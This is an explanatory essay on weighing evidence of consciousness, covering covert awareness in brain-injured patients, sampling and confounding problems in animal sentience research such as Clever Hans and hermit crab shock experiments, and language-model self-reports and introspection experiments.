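Some people who seem unaware turn out to be aware. Bodien and colleagues collected data on 353 adults with severe brain injuries, tested at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Researchers asked the patients, for example, to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, then looked for the brain activity that the task would produce. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp.

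At the bedside, 241 of the patients had not responded to any command, but 60 of them (25 per cent) responded on at least one of the brain tests. Bodien and colleagues call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. Some of the 241 had already shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Even among the 140 classed as unconscious in the bedside examination, 28 (20 per cent) responded on at least one of the brain tests.

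The study also included 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38 per cent) passed the brain tests. The other 69 would have looked unaware from their scans and recordings alone.

To pass the test, a patient must hear the command, understand it and carry out the task repeatedly without getting drowsy or losing attention, according to *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG*. Bodien and colleagues also set strict statistical standards to avoid false positives, which makes a genuine response easier to miss. Even among healthy volunteers, pass rates ranged from 70 to 100 per cent in small samples of 5 to 16 people.

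Bodien and colleagues found that the fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more than chance would produce. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.04. This is discouraging by Browning's standard, that two valid tests of the same state ought to agree, but it does not show that either test is invalid. Two tests that each miss most conscious patients will often disagree because they miss different ones, and a patient's awareness may change between tests.

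### What a positive or negative result is worth

The sensitivity of a test is the proportion of conscious patients who pass it, and its specificity is the proportion of non-conscious patients who fail it. The 112 patients who responded at the bedside give a rough estimate of sensitivity, 0.38. Nobody has a comparable estimate of specificity, because there is no group of patients known to hear the commands but have no awareness. Bodien and colleagues expect it to be high, since a patient is unlikely to produce the right pattern by accident for several minutes. Suppose the specificity is 0.95.

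A doctor has a credence of 0.30 that her patient is conscious, so her odds are 3 to 7. If he passes the test, the likelihood ratio is 0.38/0.05 = 7.6, which raises her odds to about 3.26 to 1 and her credence to 0.77. If he fails, the ratio is 0.62/0.95, or about 0.65, and her credence falls only to 0.22.

A positive result therefore raises the probability of awareness much more than a negative result lowers it. If the doctor tells the family that the test found no sign of awareness, they may think the question is settled, even though the probability has only fallen from 30 per cent to 22.

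The figure of 0.38 may not apply to her patient. A covertly conscious patient might have a more damaged brain than someone who can respond at the bedside, which would make him more likely to fail the test. Or he might have lost little except the ability to move, which would make him more likely to pass. A conscious patient who is deaf or can no longer understand speech will always fail.

Using both methods makes a doctor less likely to miss a conscious patient. Among the patients who responded at the bedside, 58 per cent of those who had both fMRI and EEG passed at least one, compared with 31 per cent of those who had only fMRI and 22 per cent of those who had only EEG. But two tests also give a non-conscious patient two chances to pass by accident. If the sensitivity rose to 0.58 and the specificity fell to 0.90, failing both tests would lower the doctor's credence that the patient is conscious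 to 0.17, and passing at least one would raise it to 0.71.

Newer evidence casts doubt on the assumed specificity. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) applied ten published analysis methods to EEG recordings from patients who had been given no commands, treating the recordings as if there had been commands, so any positive result was false. Seven methods gave positive results for at most 6.9 per cent of patients, but the other three gave them for 14 to 23 per cent. With one of those three, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven.

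The table below shows the credence the doctor would reach at different levels of specificity if she starts at 0.30 and the sensitivity stays at 0.38. The last two rows correspond to false-positive rates of 14 and 23 per cent.

| Specificity | Credence after a positive result | Credence after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

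A negative result is weak evidence whatever the test's specificity, but the strength of a positive result, and of the study's main finding, depends heavily on it. The researchers found 28 positives among the 140 patients classed as unconscious. If none of those patients had been aware, a test with a specificity of 0.95 would have produced about 7 false positives, and a test with a specificity of 0.77 about 32.

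The 28 were not necessarily errors. Many of the patients had fMRI, which Gorenshtein and colleagues did not examine, and the centres used different kinds of EEG analysis. The researchers had to reconstruct most of the methods from published descriptions, and when they wrote second versions of two methods, the results differed, in one case enormously. They caution that their rates are not clinical specificities, because a patient who hears a command without following it might produce different brain activity from one who hears nothing.

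There are still grounds for concern. The method with the highest rate compares the EEG's frequencies during the task and during rest. It comes from a 2011 paper that Bodien and colleagues cite as a source for their own methods. They also used each patient's best performance and could not say how many worse performances they had left out, which matters if repeated attempts produce more false positives.

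At least one of the faults seems fixable. The 2011 method treated measurements taken during the same command as independent, and so overestimated the strength of the evidence. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the method gave false positives for fewer than 1 per cent of new patients and still detected a response in 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between rest and imagined movement. In Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024), Bodien called for researchers to validate the tools.

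Other teams are trying cheaper or easier tests. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* describes a test that uses near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain while people try to move their tongues. It detected a response in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* reviews an earlier, larger study of the same technique, in which 7 of 50 patients without behavioural signs of awareness responded. The high pass rate among healthy volunteers is weak evidence of how many conscious patients the test would miss. In Bodien's study, healthy volunteers also did well on the tests, but most of the patients who could respond at the bedside failed them.

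Another approach is to ask less of the patient. The researchers who described the demands of the command tests also played a story to two brain-injured teenagers, and found EEG signs that their brains were processing its meaning. A test like this could detect conscious patients who can't concentrate long enough to imagine a game of tennis. But if a brain can process the meaning of a story without awareness, the test would also classify some unconscious patients as conscious.

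## Improper sampling: from a few individuals to a whole kind

A biologist with a valid test could still give a parliament bad advice, because she can test only a few animals and the law will cover millions. Suppose she shocks ten shore crabs several times each and records what they do. To advise on a law about crabs, she has to generalise from a few trials to what each crab can do, from ten crabs to their species, and from one species to thousands of others. Her results may be due to chance, the ten crabs may be unusual for shore crabs, and shore crabs may be unusual for crabs.

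### From trials to an individual

An animal's behaviour varies from moment to moment, so a single trial may show only that it was distracted or guessed well. In one experiment, seven rooks looked about 200 milliseconds longer at pictures of physically impossible events than at pictures of possible ones. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020) simulated a version of this experiment in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*. When they set the true difference at 50 milliseconds and gave each simulated bird one trial per condition, 32 per cent of the simulated experiments showed a difference in the opposite direction. With 100 trials per condition, the experiments almost always detected the true difference.

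Researchers can't always run more trials. In some memory tests, they remove the hidden food so that the animal can't find it using cues other than memory, and an animal that takes the test repeatedly may learn that searching is pointless. Researchers who think crabs may feel pain also have a reason not to shock the same crab many times.

Researchers can get excellent evidence about one individual when they can run many trials, as they did for some of Alex the parrot's abilities. But Farrar and colleagues point out that there is no formal method for generalizing from such an individual to the rest of its species.

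### From individuals to a species

Most studies of animal minds use few animals, because animals are expensive to keep and slow to train, and ethics committees want researchers to use as few as possible. Of 151 experiments published in four leading journals in 2019, 50 used ten animals or fewer, and 98 used fewer than twenty (Dacey 2020, *Anecdotal Experiments*).

Suppose a researcher picks animals at random from a species, and every animal that has a certain ability passes her test. She tests one animal and it passes. If only 5 per cent of the species had the ability, she would still see this result 5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence (one-sided), she can therefore conclude only that at least 5 per cent of the species have it.

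If a researcher tests ten animals and none passes, the share of the kind with the ability could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. This limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. For a sample of n animals, the exponent is n.

| Animals tested | Share with the ability if all pass | Share with the ability if none passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% | At most 95% |
| 7 | At least 65% | At most 35% |
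| 10 | At least 74% | At most 26% |
| 20 | At least 86% | At most 14% |
| 59 | At least 95% | At most 5% |

Studies of primate cognition usually test about seven individuals, according to Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*.

A test that misses some able animals makes failures even less informative. If animals with the ability pass only half the time, ten failures are compatible with 52 per cent of the species having it. Yet researchers often write as if they had shown that something was absent. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 84 per cent of titles that reported a non-significant result, and 64 per cent of abstracts, presented it as "no effect".

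### When one success matters

A chimpanzee named Ayumu became famous for his performance on a memory test. Digits appeared briefly in random places on a screen before white squares covered them, and he had to tap the squares in numerical order. The researchers concluded in 2007 that young chimpanzees remember numerals better than human adults do. Dacey examined the basis for this conclusion. Six of the fourteen chimpanzees at the site started the study, and four learned the task well enough for the main test. The claim about chimpanzees seems to depend on Ayumu alone, the best performer of the four. Even he was less accurate than most of the humans when the digits stayed on the screen longest.

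Dacey calls such studies "anecdotal experiments", and ranks them as stronger evidence than ordinary anecdotes but weaker than experiments with more animals. Researchers control the conditions and record the data, as in any experiment, but with so few animals they cannot simply extend the result to the rest of the species. He still thinks these studies are useful, because one success proves that at least some members of the species can do the task. A success can also show that the task does not require some other capacity. Ayumu has no language, for instance, so the task cannot require it. Dacey admits that this reasoning works only if we are sure the animal lacks the other capacity, and that for most of the interesting capacities we aren't sure. A success also doesn't show how the animal did the task.

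Proof that something is possible matters most when someone has claimed that a whole kind of animal cannot do it. If a sceptic says that no bird can count, one parrot that can count is enough to show the claim is false, however unusual the parrot is.

A single success can also tell us much more than the table suggests, because the table treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as a serious possibility, while many traits hardly vary within a species. We don't need to examine 59 healthy shore crabs to learn that shore crabs have eyes. Sentience may be similar. If so, when one adult of a species is sentient, nearly all its healthy adults probably are too.

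Suppose a zoologist has a credence of 0.3 that every healthy adult of a species has a certain ability, 0.5 that none has it, and 0.2 that 5 per cent have it. If an adult picked at random passes the test, her credence that they all have the ability rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 0.97. If she hears only that the best of twenty animals passed, her credence rises less. The chance of at least one success in twenty, if 5 per cent had the ability, would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so her credence rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.64), or about 0.70. She therefore needs to know how the researchers chose the successful animal and how many others they tried.

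### Unusual animals and unusual places

Researchers rarely pick animals at random. Webster and Rutz (2020), in *How STRANGE are your study animals?*, list seven ways in which test animals may differ from the population researchers want to describe. STRANGE is an acronym for the seven, modeled on WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), a label for the people who supply most of the data in human psychology.

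| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Social background | Pheasants that lived in groups of five learned a spatial task better than those in groups of three |
| Trappability and self-selection | Sunfish that swam into funnel traps began eating in the laboratory sooner than those caught in nets |
| Rearing history | Jumping spiders raised in captivity explored less than wild ones |
| Acclimation and habituation | Green turtles swam less and fed more on the day after tagging than on the day itself |
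| Natural changes in responsiveness | Honeybees learn best in the morning |
| Genetic make-up | Losing fights early in life affected a laboratory strain of rats differently from wild-type rats |
| Experience | Chaffinches that researchers had caught and released sang less at a simulated rival |

Improper sampling could easily distort evidence about pain. If a biologist catches crabs in baited traps, she may get mostly bold ones. Bold crabs might put up with more shocks before leaving a shelter, and the species would then look less sensitive than it is.

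Webster and Rutz ask researchers to design more varied samples, declare how unusual their animals are, and discuss how this affects their conclusions. The Scientist's *STRANGE framework addresses bias in animal behavior research* reported in 2021 that the journal Ethology would require authors to do this, and acta ethologica's *Instructions For Authors Announcement* introduced similar rules. But Webster and Rutz admit that their examples show only what can affect behaviour. They suspect that biased samples are common and call for studies to find out how common.

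In their reply, *It's not just the animals that are STRANGE*, Farrar and Ostojić agree that sampling bias is probably a major problem but want a more comprehensive and cautious approach. As the title suggests, the animals are only part of the sample. Researchers also choose a place, an apparatus and a way of measuring, and any of these may be atypical.

One example is the cylinder task, in which an animal must reach around to the open end of a transparent tube to get food without first bumping into the side. Farrar and colleagues compared results for the same species at different sites. Squirrel monkeys had a median score of 5 per cent in Kyoto and 60 per cent in St Andrews, and no Kyoto monkey beat the St Andrews median. If the Kyoto monkeys had belonged to another species, the gap would probably have looked like a species difference. Great tits scored 80 per cent in the first study of them,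 then 38 and 41 per cent in two others, and 0 per cent in a pilot with a larger tube.

Farrar and colleagues then simulated 100 chimpanzee sites and 100 bonobo sites, each with 100 animals, making animals at the same site more alike than animals at different sites. They drew ten chimpanzees from one site and ten bonobos from another, compared the two groups with a standard statistical test, and repeated this 100,000 times. They had made the bonobos warier of new things, and the test detected this difference 66 per cent of the time. Both species had the same average self-control, but the test still found a significant difference 49 per cent of the time, compared with the 5 per cent a researcher would expect at the usual threshold.

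Their settings explain why the rate was so high. For self-control, the standard deviation was 10 between sites, 10 between individuals within a site, and 5 for measurement error. The average of ten animals from one site has a variance of 10² + (10² + 5²)/10 = 112.5, or a standard deviation of 10.6. The test treats the ten animals as independent draws from the whole species, so it includes only the variation within the site and gives a standard deviation of about 3.5. Testing more animals at the same site would barely help, because the variance between sites would remain. Testing one animal from each of ten sites would reduce the true standard deviation to 4.7.

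In this simulation, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of only 0.66/0.49, or about 1.3, so it should raise a credence of 0.5 in a species difference to 0.57. If the false-positive rate had been 5 per cent, the same result could have raised it to 0.93. The exact figures assume that sites differ as much as individuals do. Real sites may often differ less, though for the squirrel monkeys the gap was enormous.

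### Small studies and missing results

A small study is also likely to miss a real effect. Its power is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if the effect exists. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues estimated the power of studies of learning, memory and decision-making in animals. They reanalysed 28 papers that had pooled the results of earlier studies, and used the pooled averages as estimates of the true effects. The original studies had an average power of 17 per cent, or 9 per cent after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave out null ones.

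At such low power, a study usually reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. Mizuno and colleagues estimate that significant results overstated the true effects on average almost threefold before the correction and almost eightfold after it. Of the 31 pooled averages that had been significant, 18 no longer were. If a study has a 9 per cent chance of a positive result when the effect is real and a 5 per cent chance when it isn't, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is only 1.8.

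These estimates are themselves uncertain. Nobody can count unpublished studies, so the correction relies on patterns such as small studies reporting larger effects, which can have other causes. Many of the pooled studies examined how stress or diet affects learning in rodents, and experiments on pain in crabs may be better or worse.

*The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021) gives more direct evidence that some results go unpublished. It surveyed 210 researchers, about a fifth of those contacted. The median researcher had published, or expected to publish, 80 per cent of their studies. Of the 144 who explained why the rest went unpublished, 31 mentioned inconclusive results and 29 mentioned negative or uninteresting ones. Others cited weak designs or a lack of time. So a published success may be the best of several attempts, just as Ayumu was the best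 of several chimpanzees.

### From species to larger groups, and the unit the law should use

Researchers prefer animals that are cheap and easy to keep. *What we (don't) know about parrot welfare* found far more research on amazon parrots, budgerigars and cockatiels than on cockatoos or lovebirds, and too large a share of it came from laboratories. The problem is worse for insects. Biologists who score insects on Birch's eight criteria usually pool the evidence from a whole order, such as the bees, wasps and ants, and give it one score. Fischer and colleagues point out that most of the data on this order come from fairly large, social bees and wasps, while most of its species are tiny, solitary, parasitic wasps. Evidence that honeybees learn well may be a poor guide to the minds of these wasps.

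Pooling evidence can also give a group a higher score than any single species in it. Cockroaches and termites meet six of the eight criteria, including flexible self-protection. Flies and mosquitoes also meet six, including trade-offs between harm and reward. Insects as a whole meet seven. Scoring by order can produce the opposite error, since an unstudied order gets a low score even if its close relatives score highly.

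A legislature could try to avoid these errors by classifying individuals. Doctors have to do this with unresponsive patients because brain injuries differ so much. But no inspector could test every crab in a fish market, and a failed test would be weak evidence anyway. Individual classification makes more sense for a few well-studied animals, such as the parrot Alex, whose own record supports a claim under Wise's test.

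Species are a better unit biologically, because healthy members of a species usually have much the same nervous system. But they are awkward to use in law, because there are no data on most invertebrate species and a cook may not be able to tell one crab species from another.

Legislatures tend to protect animals in large groups, and Fischer and colleagues give precedent, consistency and simplicity as the reasons. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds as a class, apart from those used in research and farming, when the evidence came mostly from pigeons. Fischer and colleagues judge that birds then clearly met only three of the eight criteria. They commend the decision and argue that insects, for which the evidence is better, deserve some caution too. Legislators were right to generalise from pigeons to other birds, but that does not show that it is safe to generalise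 from honeybees to parasitic wasps.

How far a finding extends depends on the trait. Every insect species that biologists have examined has at least some of the genes for detecting harmful stimuli, so it is reasonable to expect some of them in other insects. Social living, by contrast, arose three times within one subfamily of bees and disappeared as many as twelve times. Social living probably doesn't bear on sentience, but Fischer and colleagues use it as an analogy for traits that may. They want researchers to consider a trait's evolutionary history before deciding how widely to apply a finding. There is no particular reason why sentience should begin or end at the boundary of an order, which is a convenient label.

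The best unit also depends on which animals a decision will affect. Suppose a tenth of the species in the bees' order resemble honeybees and have a 0.5 probability of being sentient, while the rest are tiny wasps with a probability of 0.1. For a species picked at random from the order, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. A minister drafting rules for beekeepers should use 0.5, because beekeepers do not keep the wasps, but she should use 0.1 if she is regulating the sale of parasitic wasps for pest control. A statute can still name the whole order for simplicity if it lets ministers set different rules for the groups within it.

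## Confused causation: when something else explains the evidence

A larger sample does not help when researchers are wrong about the cause of a behaviour. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was usually right, even when strangers asked the questions. In 1904 a committee that included a circus manager looked for trickery and found none.

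The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his study of Hans in 1907, wondered whether the horse was getting the answers from the people around him. If Hans could add, it should not matter whether anyone else knew the sum. So von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, and neither man heard the other's number. Hans tapped the right sum in 3 of 31 trials. When they repeated the trials knowing the sums, he was right in 29 of 31.

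Hans also usually failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the count reached the right number. They did not know they were doing it. When Pfungst made these movements deliberately, he could start and stop the tapping without asking a question.

The head movements were a confounder, meaning another cause that could produce the evidence without the mental capacity. Statisticians often use the word more narrowly, for a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Hans was very good at reading people, but his tapping wasn't evidence that he could add.

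### What a rival cause does to a credence

Suppose a biologist has a credence of 0.20 that a species is sentient, and she then sees injured members of that species pull away from whatever hurt them. She thinks a sentient species would do this with probability 0.8 and a non-sentient one with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds rise from 1/4 to 2 and her credence to about 0.67.

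A colleague then tells her about a reflex that would make even a non-sentient species pull away 70 per cent of the time. The ratio is now 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and her credence should be only about 0.22. If she thinks there is an even chance that a non-sentient species would have this reflex, she can average 0.1 and 0.7 to get 0.4. The ratio is then 2, and her credence is 0.33.

The reflex removes most of the support for sentience, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 0.20, where she started. A critic who finds a confounder has shown that the evidence is weak, not that the animal feels nothing. Pfungst went further by testing Hans in conditions where a horse that could add would behave differently from one that read cues. Hans's failures in those conditions were evidence that he couldn't add.

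### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Nearly all animals can detect injury and move away by reflex, so withdrawal alone is weak evidence of pain. The biologist Elwood (2012), in *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans*, argues that trade-offs are better evidence. An animal in pain should respond differently depending on what else it wants, whereas a reflex should be much the same whatever the animal stands to lose.

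Hermit crabs are good subjects for this test because they live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available. In experiments published in 2009, Elwood and Appel gave crabs small shocks to the abdomen inside their shells. Some crabs had shells from a snail species they prefer, and others had shells from one they like less.

In one experiment, crabs received one-second shocks every two seconds, each stronger than the last, and most eventually left their shells. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reports that they left preferred shells at an average of 17.7 volts and less preferred shells at 14.99 volts.

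*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* notes that the crabs' first visible response, a brief withdrawal or "shrug", came at the same voltage in both kinds of shell. The shrug looks like a reflex, and it serves as a control for how much current each shell let through. If the preferred shells had let less through, the shrug should have come later in them too.

The preferred shells may have been physically harder to leave. A later experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation, because it used a single species of shell and changed the smell of the water. The shocks started at 1 volt and rose by 1 volt every ten seconds until the crab left or the shock reached 25 volts. With no added odour, 95 per cent of the crabs left. With the odour of an animal that does not prey on them, 80 per cent left, and with the odour of a predator, 41 per cent left.

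Elwood interprets this as a trade-off between avoiding shocks and avoiding predators. However, a highly concentrated odour from a non-predator also kept crabs in their shells, so part of the effect may be a response to strong smells in general. The predator's odour did not change the voltage at which crabs left, although Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, say that it did. The disagreement may matter little, since a crab that stayed in its shell up to 25 volts has no leaving voltage to record.

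The shocks also changed how the crabs behaved afterwards. In another experiment, the researchers gave each crab ten 8-volt shocks, too weak to drive most of them out of their shells, and then offered those that stayed a new shell of the same species. These crabs approached the new shell sooner, probed it less before entering and were more likely to move in than crabs that had received no shocks. A further study found similar changes a day later, which we would not expect a reflex to cause.

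Elwood concludes that it is impossible to put these findings down to reflexes. He adds that they do not prove the crabs feel pain.

### Weighing costs without feeling them

With reflexes ruled out, the strongest remaining alternative to felt pain is that the crab's nervous system weighs the shock against the shell unconsciously. The shock pushes the crab towards leaving, while the quality of the shell and the smell of a predator push it towards staying, and the crab gets out when the first push is stronger. The shock could also lower the value that the crab's memory attaches to its shell, which would explain its interest in a new one the next day.

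Brown and Birch accept that a painful experience probably requires central processing, but point out that brains do a great deal of central processing unconsciously, such as controlling posture. Blindsight is a more striking example. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part or all of their visual field, yet what is there can still guide their actions. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) describes a patient who reported total blindness but steered around obstacles while walking down a long corridor.

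A trade-off can require very few neurons. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302. When researchers put a harmful barrier of copper or fructose between the worm and a smell that usually means food, it is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or it has not eaten for a few hours. In some of these decisions, two sensory neurons send opposing signals to a third, which in effect adds them up, and hunger alters the strength of the signals. Brown and Birch find no sign that the worm represents food or danger as things in the world, rather than just responding to chemicals that attract or repel it, but they do not claim to know that it feels nothing.

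Brown and Birch think hermit crabs are doing something more elaborate. When a crab judges a shell, it takes account of size, weight, colour and fit, using sight, touch or memory. It also considers whether a rival looks likely to win a fight. They think combining so much information into an overall evaluation raises the probability that feelings are involved, but not by much on its own. They conclude that trade-offs in isolation are not yet strong evidence.

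Learning to avoid a shock is not decisive evidence of pain either. Elwood's 2012 article mentions that crabs without brains could still learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks, apparently using clusters of nerve cells in the thorax. If those clusters feel nothing, simple avoidance learning can happen without pain.

How much the crab experiments should change someone's mind depends on how they expected animals without feelings to behave. A sceptic who thought such animals had only reflexes might have put the probability of seeing trade-offs in non-sentient crabs at 0.1. On the earlier figures, his probability that crabs are sentient should rise from 0.20 to 0.67. Another sceptic, who already thought that unconscious weighing was common, might have put the probability of trade-offs at 0.7, and his probability of sentience should rise only to 0.22. Brown and Birch similarly say that trade-offs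 refute people who dismiss insects as reflex machines, but may do little to persuade someone who is well informed and neutral.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Brown and Birch know of no study that tests whether people can make such trade-offs unconsciously, and researchers disagree about whether unconscious emotions exist at all. Some scientists would default to the unconscious explanation, following Morgan's canon, a rule against crediting animals with higher mental faculties than are needed to explain their behaviour.

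A character in Birch's essay, written as a dialogue, argues the other way. When a dog chases a ball, we could suppose that it is excited, or that it has an unfelt state with the same effects. We do not explain human behaviour by unfelt excitement, so it seems arbitrary to invent it for dogs. The argument is less convincing for crabs, whose nervous systems are much less like ours, but it is a reason to think that the unconscious explanation also relies on assumptions.

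Sentient animals may also make careful trade-offs less often than people who treat this behavior as evidence of sentience assume. Severe pain grabs attention and makes people worse at other tasks. Someone who has just stubbed a toe, for example, may find it hard to weigh options. If pain often affects animals the same way, trade-offs are less probable in a sentient animal, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

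Brown and Birch want experiments that distinguish between kinds of trade-off. They describe one in which bumblebees chose between a feeder at room temperature and an uncomfortably hot one. Most bees accepted the heat when the hot feeder offered much sweeter food. They chose where to land before feeling the heat or tasting the food, so they must have relied on memory or learned associations. That rules out a simple contest between two immediate sensations, like the worm's, but the bees could still have been following habits learned through unconscious signals of reward. Researchers could compare how much sugar it takes to attract a bee to a hot feeder from memory with how much it takes to keep her there once she feels the heat. A difference might show that current heat captures her attention in a way that remembered heat does not.

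### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one experiment leaves the matter open, so the biologist looks for other markers. Starting again from her credence of 0.20, she finds two, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 when considered alone. If they are independent, her odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, and her credence is 0.80. If the second only repeats the first, it has a ratio of 1 once she knows about the first, so her odds are only 1 and her credence is 0.50. If the markers partly overlap, so that the second still has a ratio of 2, her odds are 2 and her credence is 0.67.

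The two markers are independent in the sense meant here if they don't tend to occur together in non-sentient animals. They can still be correlated across the whole animal kingdom, since sentient animals will often have both. Limping and wound-tending may not be independent, because a single reflex could produce both in non-sentient animals.

Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, finds a great deal of overlap among the eight criteria that Birch and his colleagues used for crabs. Some of the anatomical criteria imply one another, and she also identifies less obvious overlaps among the behavioural ones.

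| Criterion | Overlap that Irvine identifies |
|---|---|
| Nociceptors; integrative brain regions | Any animal with integrated nociception has both |
| Integrated nociception | Trade-offs are indirect evidence for it |
| Analgesia | The weak form seems to come with any system of nociceptors; a stronger form depends on the behavioural criteria |
| Analgesia preference | Learning to take painkillers, or to go where they are, is associative learning; putting them before other needs is a kind of trade-off |

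A convincing trade-off is therefore direct evidence for one criterion and indirect evidence for four others: nociceptors, integrative regions, integrated nociception and the weak form of analgesia. If researchers then confirmed all four directly, the animal would score five, the threshold for protection, although the trade-off had already suggested that it met four of the five criteria. A checklist would treat this animal the same as one that scored five on more independent evidence.

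Irvine also uses the nematode as a warning. By her count, it meets three of the framework's criteria (nociceptors, analgesia and associative learning), enough to count as substantial evidence of sentience under the framework. But she thinks the worm probably isn't sentient, because it fails many of the others, including the one about integrative brain regions.

She considers the list a reasonable way to organise existing studies but a poor guide to which study to do next. She would give priority to studies of trade-offs, then to studies of self-protection and associative learning in forms that a simple reflex could not produce. She ranks experiments with painkillers lower because they add little once the other results are in, though they remain useful to vets.

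Dependent markers still have some value. A biologist who infers from a crab's behaviour that it has nociceptors may have misread the behaviour, and finding the nociceptors would reassure her. But she should count the finding as a check on her first result rather than as independent evidence. *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience* recommends Bayesian methods for combining several sources of evidence, but these methods, like models that combine dozens of indicators, still require someone to estimate how far the markers overlap.

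### Self-reports of language models

The most direct evidence of people's feelings is what they say about them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also produce sentences about feelings, but they may do so only because developers train them on enormous amounts of text in which people describe their own pain, fear and pleasure.

*What Has Feelings?*, a 2023 Aeon essay by Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews, describes the problem. We usually trust reports of pain because people tend to make them when they are in pain. A language model learns which words people use and when, and it can reproduce those patterns whether or not it feels anything. A fluent description of suffering is about as likely from a model without feelings as from one with them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Birch calls this the gaming problem. The argument leaves open whether language models have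 feelings and shows only that their conversation is poor evidence either way.

Bayne, Seth and colleagues make a similar point in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. Following commands may be a very specific sign of consciousness in a patient with a brain injury but tell us almost nothing about whether an AI system is conscious.

Replacing self-reports with behaviour does not necessarily remove the confounder. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) adapts the trade-off test from animals to language models, but the pain and pleasure exist only as descriptions in the prompt. Human writing contains many examples of people giving something up to avoid pain, so a model could have learned to make such trade-offs from text. Learning from text cannot explain why a crab leaves its shell in an animal version of the test.

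Pfungst removed his confounder by keeping the answer from the questioners. The equivalent for AI would be to keep human talk about experience out of the training text. In one test of this kind, listed by Bayne and colleagues, researchers isolate an AI system and check whether it develops ideas about inner experience by itself and uses them appropriately. Today's language models are unsuitable for this test because their training text is full of talk about experience, and it would be hard to filter out every trace.

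Pfungst also produced the suspected cause deliberately and watched what happened. Lindsey (2026) does something similar in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. He accepts that training text gives a model "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", so he changes the model's internal state and checks whether its report changes to match.

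A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern representing that concept. He then asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and added the pattern to its activations as it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and remained coherent. The first requirement ruled out cases where the model wrote about dust and only then noticed what it had written.

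Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective settings. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect anything. Its false-positive rate is therefore probably below 3 per cent, by the same calculation that gave the limits for small animal samples. At those rates, a positive report multiplies the odds that someone has injected a concept by roughly seven or more.

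Lindsey also tested two more mundane explanations. The injection might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, but it did not produce more positive answers to unrelated questions. Or the model might have claimed to detect a thought because that gave it a way to mention the concept. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

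Most attempts failed, though, even at the best settings. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything, even though the injected concept had plainly influenced the denial itself. Injecting a pattern is also very different from ordinary use, and the experiment checks only whether the model detected the injection and identified the concept. In some examples, the model described an emotional reaction. Lindsey could not verify these descriptions and says they may be embellishments, so human text explains them as well as it did before the experiment.

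He says that the experiments do not address whether AI systems have subjective experience. A network might contain a mechanism that registers unusual activity and triggers a "yes" without any experience.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly identifies such a mechanism in Gemma3-27B, a model that outside researchers can inspect. Some features of the network respond to the disturbance and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". Before its later stages of training, the model claimed to detect something in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not the researchers had injected anything. Another model became able to tell the difference after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. As with the worm, a fairly simple circuit seems to explain part of the behaviour. That alone does not rule out experience, since human pain also depends on circuits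 of neurons, but it gives sceptics a specific explanation other than consciousness.

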